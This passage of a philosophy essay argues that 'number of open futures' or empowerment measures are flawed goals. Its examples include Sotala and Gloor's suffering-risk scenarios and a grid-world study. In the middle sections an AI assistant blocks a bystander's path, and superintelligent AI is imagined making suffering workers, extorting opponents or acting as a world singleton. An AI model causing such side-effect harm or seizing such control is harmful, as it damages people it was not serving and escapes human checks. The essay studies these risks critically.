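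Extinction could also serve as the standard. If people in the open hell could painlessly end their world, every reasonable person might prefer that to any of the 64 futures. The rule would then exclude all 64, leaving extinction as the only option to count.

Leaving out inferior options also causes problems in good worlds. Gustafsson uses Sugden's example of a dental operation that can be painful, have side effects, or have neither drawback. Reasonable people can disagree about whether pain or side effects are worse, but all would prefer the version with neither. Gustafsson argues that if freedom of choice were valuable for its own sake, we would have to accept all of the following.

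1. A choice between the painful version and the one with side effects offers better freedom than the painful version alone, because a reasonable person could choose either.
2. Adding the version with neither drawback cannot make this freedom worse.
3. All three versions together offer no better freedom than the version with neither drawback alone, because every reasonable person would choose that one.
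4. By transitivity, the version with neither drawback, on its own, offers better freedom than the painful version on its own.
5. A single option offers no choice at all, so neither version can offer better freedom than the other.

The last two claims contradict each other. Gustafsson concludes that freedom of choice is not valuable for its own sake, though it often helps people get better outcomes.

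The argument is about choice, but anyone who counts futures has to reject one of its steps too. Someone who uses a plain count has to reject the third, since on that count three options are always better than one. Thomas Hurka defends this by arguing that someone with ten options, instead of just the best of them, can reject nine and be responsible for rejecting them. Gustafsson replies with the example of an employee whose boss offers to let her take any salary lower than her present one. She now has many more options to refuse, but it is hard to see any value in that.

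One could instead reject the second step and count only the options that someone might reasonably choose from the set as it stands. Adding the version with neither drawback would then reduce the count from two to one. Suppose that a disease affects all 16 of the garden's futures, and a cure would add a seventeenth that everybody would prefer to the rest. The garden's score would fall from 16 to 1, so a society that maximised this score would have a reason to suppress the cure. Plain counting doesn't have this implication, so it is the better method in this respect.

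### Suffering on a vast scale

The open hell is an invented example, but in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue that something like it could happen in several ways. They define a suffering risk as the risk of an outcome with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all the suffering on Earth so far. Even a small unhappy minority could suffer this much in total, since one published estimate is that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds.

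- Competition might favour unhappy minds. If anxious workers turned out to be the most productive, an economy of minds running on computers could fill up with them.
- Technology could make cruelty easier. People might keep prisoners alive indefinitely in order to torture them, or create sentient characters for players to hurt in games.
- A superintelligent AI might build worker programs that feel pain, if pain were the most efficient way to control their behaviour.
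- It might also simulate conscious beings in order to study them, or mistreat them in order to extort something from an opponent who cares about suffering.
- An AI with nearly the right values might have one disastrous flaw, such as putting some tradition ahead of the relief of pain. Sotala and Gloor mention Victorians who opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams.

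Some of these dangers grow as people become able to do more. In one of Sotala and Gloor's scenarios, the creators of the first superintelligence instruct it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Sotala and Gloor think this would practically guarantee that some people would use theirs for widespread cruelty. But someone who valued only the number of open futures would have good reason to favour the policy.

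A defender could reply that the victims of cruelty usually have few options, so cruelty would lower a measure that included them. This is a good reply for prisoners, but it is less convincing for worker programs that suffer while they solve varied problems and whose lives could go in many different ways. It also fails for nonhuman victims if the measure covers only humans, as Heitzig and Potham's measure of power does. Sotala and Gloor list an exclusive concern for humans among the reasons an AI might ignore suffering in its own programs and simulations.

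Keeping futures open can also help prevent suffering. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by Ben West that people are generally lazy, not evil, and tolerate cruelty when it is the easiest way to get what they want. Meat grown from cells could end factory farming if it became cheaper, and a society that keeps more lines of research open is more likely to find such alternatives. But a plain count of reachable futures rises just as much when a society finds new ways to be cruel.

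Preventing the worst outcomes can even lower the world's score on this measure. Sotala and Gloor think that a superintelligence with suitable values could prevent almost any of these outcomes if it became a "singleton", the single highest decision-maker in the world. If it used this power only to make terrible futures unreachable, fewer futures would remain reachable, and the score would fall.

A futures measure has one advantage as a goal for an AI system. Sotala and Gloor describe Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to design such systems so that a small error could not turn them into producers of suffering. A system that maximised a full account of human values could do enormous harm if an error reversed the sign of its goal. The same error in a system that maximised the number of live futures would make it minimise them, and so aim for extinction rather than suffering, because the count does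 not measure suffering. For the same reason, even a system that worked exactly as intended would not count the suffering in an open hell against it.

### Settled worlds and how to break ties

Suppose we add a fifth world to the example, the settled terrible world, which has one live future with suffering 100 and no happiness. It differs from the settled good world only in how people fare, and some futures measures give both the same score as extinction.

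| World | Number of live futures | Volume | Logarithm of outcomes | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled good world | 1 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Settled terrible world | 1 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The logarithms depend on counting the extinct state as one outcome. Someone who relied on either measure would have to be indifferent between a very good life for everyone, unrelieved misery and an empty world.

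Geometry can break part of this tie. If two sets have the same volume, we can compare their areas, then their lengths, and finally the number of points they contain. Each settled world contains one point and extinction contains none, so extinction comes last. But the two settled worlds still tie, because the number and arrangement of futures don't indicate whether life in them is good.

We need information about welfare to distinguish those two worlds. Foster describes three rules by Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu that combine the number of options with the quality of the best one. The next table applies them to all five worlds, using the logarithm of outcomes for openness and the total view for quality. The rules cover only sets with at least one option, so giving extinction a quality of 0 is a further assumption.

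| Rule | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Openness first, with quality to break ties | Open hell, garden, settled good world, extinction, settled terrible world |
| Quality first, with openness to break ties | Settled good world, garden, extinction, open hell, settled terrible world |
| One world ranks above another only if it is at least as high on both scales and higher on one | The garden and the settled good world rank above extinction, which ranks above the settled terrible world. The open hell ranks above the settled terrible world, but no other pair has a ranking. |

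All three rules rank extinction above the settled terrible world, so a tie-breaker is enough to make extinction the right choice in some cases. If we broke ties by strict negative utilitarianism instead of the total view, extinction would also rank above the settled good world.

If openness comes first, quality is only a tie-breaker and rarely affects the ranking. If the settled terrible world gained a second terrible future, it would rank above the settled good world, however good life there was. If quality comes first, openness matters only between the two terrible worlds, where it favours the one with more ways to suffer. Requiring agreement on both scales avoids these results, but then the theory gives no guidance to someone who must choose between extinction and the open hell.

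We could also give each scale some weight and average them, but Foster shows that the ranking of two sets can then reverse when both gain the same option. Suppose one set has three options, the best with a quality of 7, and another has four options, the best with a quality of 5. With equal weights, the averages are 5 and 4.5. If both sets gain an option with a quality of 8, the averages become 6 and 6.5, so the second set now ranks higher.

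### Successors with more options

A futures measure that adds up the possible futures of all beings can favour replacing people, much as the total view can. Suppose ten people have 16 possible futures each, which makes 160, and ten artificial successors would have 40 each, which makes 400. If only one group can exist, the successors score higher. They would score higher even if they were miserable, whereas on the total view they would need more total well-being than the people.

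*Maximizing Possible Futures* comes close to endorsing such a replacement. It lets an agent sacrifice an old part of a system for new possibilities elsewhere, and the agent "might allow the old aspect to die, or even take action to destroy it". Other futures can make up for those lost when a person dies, so people have no firm protection.

The best reply is that a world with both groups usually has more options than a world with either alone. In the example, people and successors together would have 560 options. Replacement then scores higher only if the groups compete for resources. If the resources people use could support five more successors, replacing people would give 15 successors with 600 options in total. The essay's condition for replacement is that the old part's resources would do more elsewhere, and advanced successors might well meet it. The instrumental case for preserving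 people depends on whether that condition is met.

If we counted each person's options separately, we could say that no gain for successors justifies taking away the options of someone who already exists. This would rule out killing people to make room, but it would also rule out much else, because one person's options often depend on what others do.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested how often this happens in a simple simulation. On a five-by-five grid, a simulated user and a bystander each tried to reach a series of goals while an AI assistant moved boxes that could block their way. The researchers trained the assistant to maximise the user's empowerment, which they measured three steps ahead. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

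They used 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant.

| What the assistant could do | Layouts where the bystander lost empowerment |
|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% |
| Move any box | 31% |
| Move any box or freeze the bystander | 27% |

The assistant had no goal of harming the bystander. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the square the bystander was trying to reach and then stayed on that square. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because moving it would not have helped the user.

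These percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants would do this. The grids were tiny, the simulated people did not adapt to the assistant, and the program that generated the layouts searched for places where boxes could trap someone. The results also don't show that maximising options is worse than other ways of helping. When Yang and colleagues instead trained the assistant that had the freezing power to pursue the user's likely goal, the bystander lost empowerment in 96% of layouts. They suggest this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference.

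They also tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment in a separate set of 110 layouts. An assistant that considered only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. When the assistant maximised the sum instead, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. But the user was less successful at reaching goals, and the measure does not determine how much of one person's success to give up for another's options.

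Adding up people's options can also hide a severe loss. If one person goes from 2 bits to 5 and another from 2 to 0, the sum rises from 4 to 5. Under Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse formula, with the inequality parameter set to 1, combined power instead falls from 1 to about −0.04.

Even so, the formula doesn't protect someone who has no power left. If one person has 2 bits and another has none, their combined power is about −0.32. If the second person dies and stays in the calculation with zero bits, the score doesn't change. If we drop the dead from the calculation, the score rises to 2, so killing the person with the fewest options would count as an improvement. Keeping the set of people fixed prevents that rise, but the score still doesn't fall when someone with no power dies, so we would need a separate reason not to kill them.

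### Betting on more futures

People who want to keep futures open may still be willing to risk extinction. Suppose a society with 16 live futures can take a gamble that will end all sentient life with probability *p* and otherwise raise the number of futures to 64. If the society maximises its expected score, the risk it will accept depends on how it scores futures.

| Score | Certain 16 futures | Gamble | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
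|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 16 | 64(1 − *p*) | 75% |
| Base-2 logarithm, with the extinct state counted as one outcome | 4 | 6(1 − *p*) | 33% |
| Base-2 logarithm, with extinction as an empty set | 4 | −∞ for any *p* above zero | 0% |

The society is indifferent at the highest acceptable risk. With a plain count, for example, a quarter of 64 is 16. If we counted the extinct state as one more outcome for each live world, the limit in the second row would fall from 33% to about 32%.

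The plain count leads to extreme gambling when the same gamble is offered repeatedly. Suppose that each gamble has a 70% chance of causing extinction and otherwise multiplies the number of futures by four. The expected number rises by a fifth each time, so by this count the society should always accept. After ten gambles, the expected number has risen from 16 to about 99, but the society has only about a six in a million chance of still existing. The expected number is high because the society would have nearly 17 million futures if it survived.

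The gamble looks worse when the quality of the futures is considered. Suppose the 16 futures are those of the garden and the 64 are those of the open hell. A plain count still favours the gamble up to a 75% risk of extinction, although the society would be giving up a good life for either death or misery. The total view rejects the gamble at every risk level, since the garden is worth 8 and both extinction and the open hell are worth less. Strict negative utilitarianism accepts it only if extinction is at least 98% likely, because the expected suffering is then no more than the garden's suffering of 2.

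The logarithm is more cautious because each doubling of the number of futures adds the same amount to the score. But if the extinct state counts as one outcome, the highest acceptable risk of one third depends on how finely we divide the live futures. If we split each live future into 1,024 slightly different ones, certainty scores 14 and a successful gamble scores 16, while extinction still scores zero. The highest acceptable risk then falls to 12.5%, although nothing about the choice has changed. The plain count doesn't have this problem, because the split multiplies both of its numbers by 1,024.

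This version of the logarithm also justifies reckless gambles where there is least to gain from openness. The settled good world scores zero, the same as extinction, so by this measure its people should accept a 99% risk of extinction for a 1% chance of having two live futures, even if life in both would be worse than the life they have.

Treating extinction as an empty set rules out every gamble of this kind when there is a perfectly safe alternative, but real options all carry some risk of extinction, so they tie at minus infinity. Minimising the probability of extinction first, and using the number of futures only to break ties, would repair the rule but make the smallest difference in risk decisive. For example, a settled terrible world with a one in a million chance of extinction would rank above a garden with a two in a million chance.

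Rules that don't use expected scores have similar difficulties. Under the maximin principle, we should choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, which means keeping the certain 16 futures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects that extinction is a possible result of anything we do, so under maximin we should act as if it were about to happen and "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". Sotala and Gloor answer that extinction is not the worst case, because some possible futures contain enormous suffering, and under maximin we should avoid those futures. A defender of the plain count cannot give this answer, because on that view nothing is worse than extinction. If every action carries some risk of extinction, every worst case scores zero and maximin ranks all the actions equally.

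Bostrom prefers a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. If the 16 futures are acceptable, maxipok also favours keeping them, since the gamble could only make an acceptable outcome less likely. Sotala and Gloor stress that existential catastrophe, as Bostrom defines it, can include a future of vast suffering as well as extinction. On that reading, maxipok would reject both the gamble and the open hell, but only because someone had already judged which futures were acceptable.
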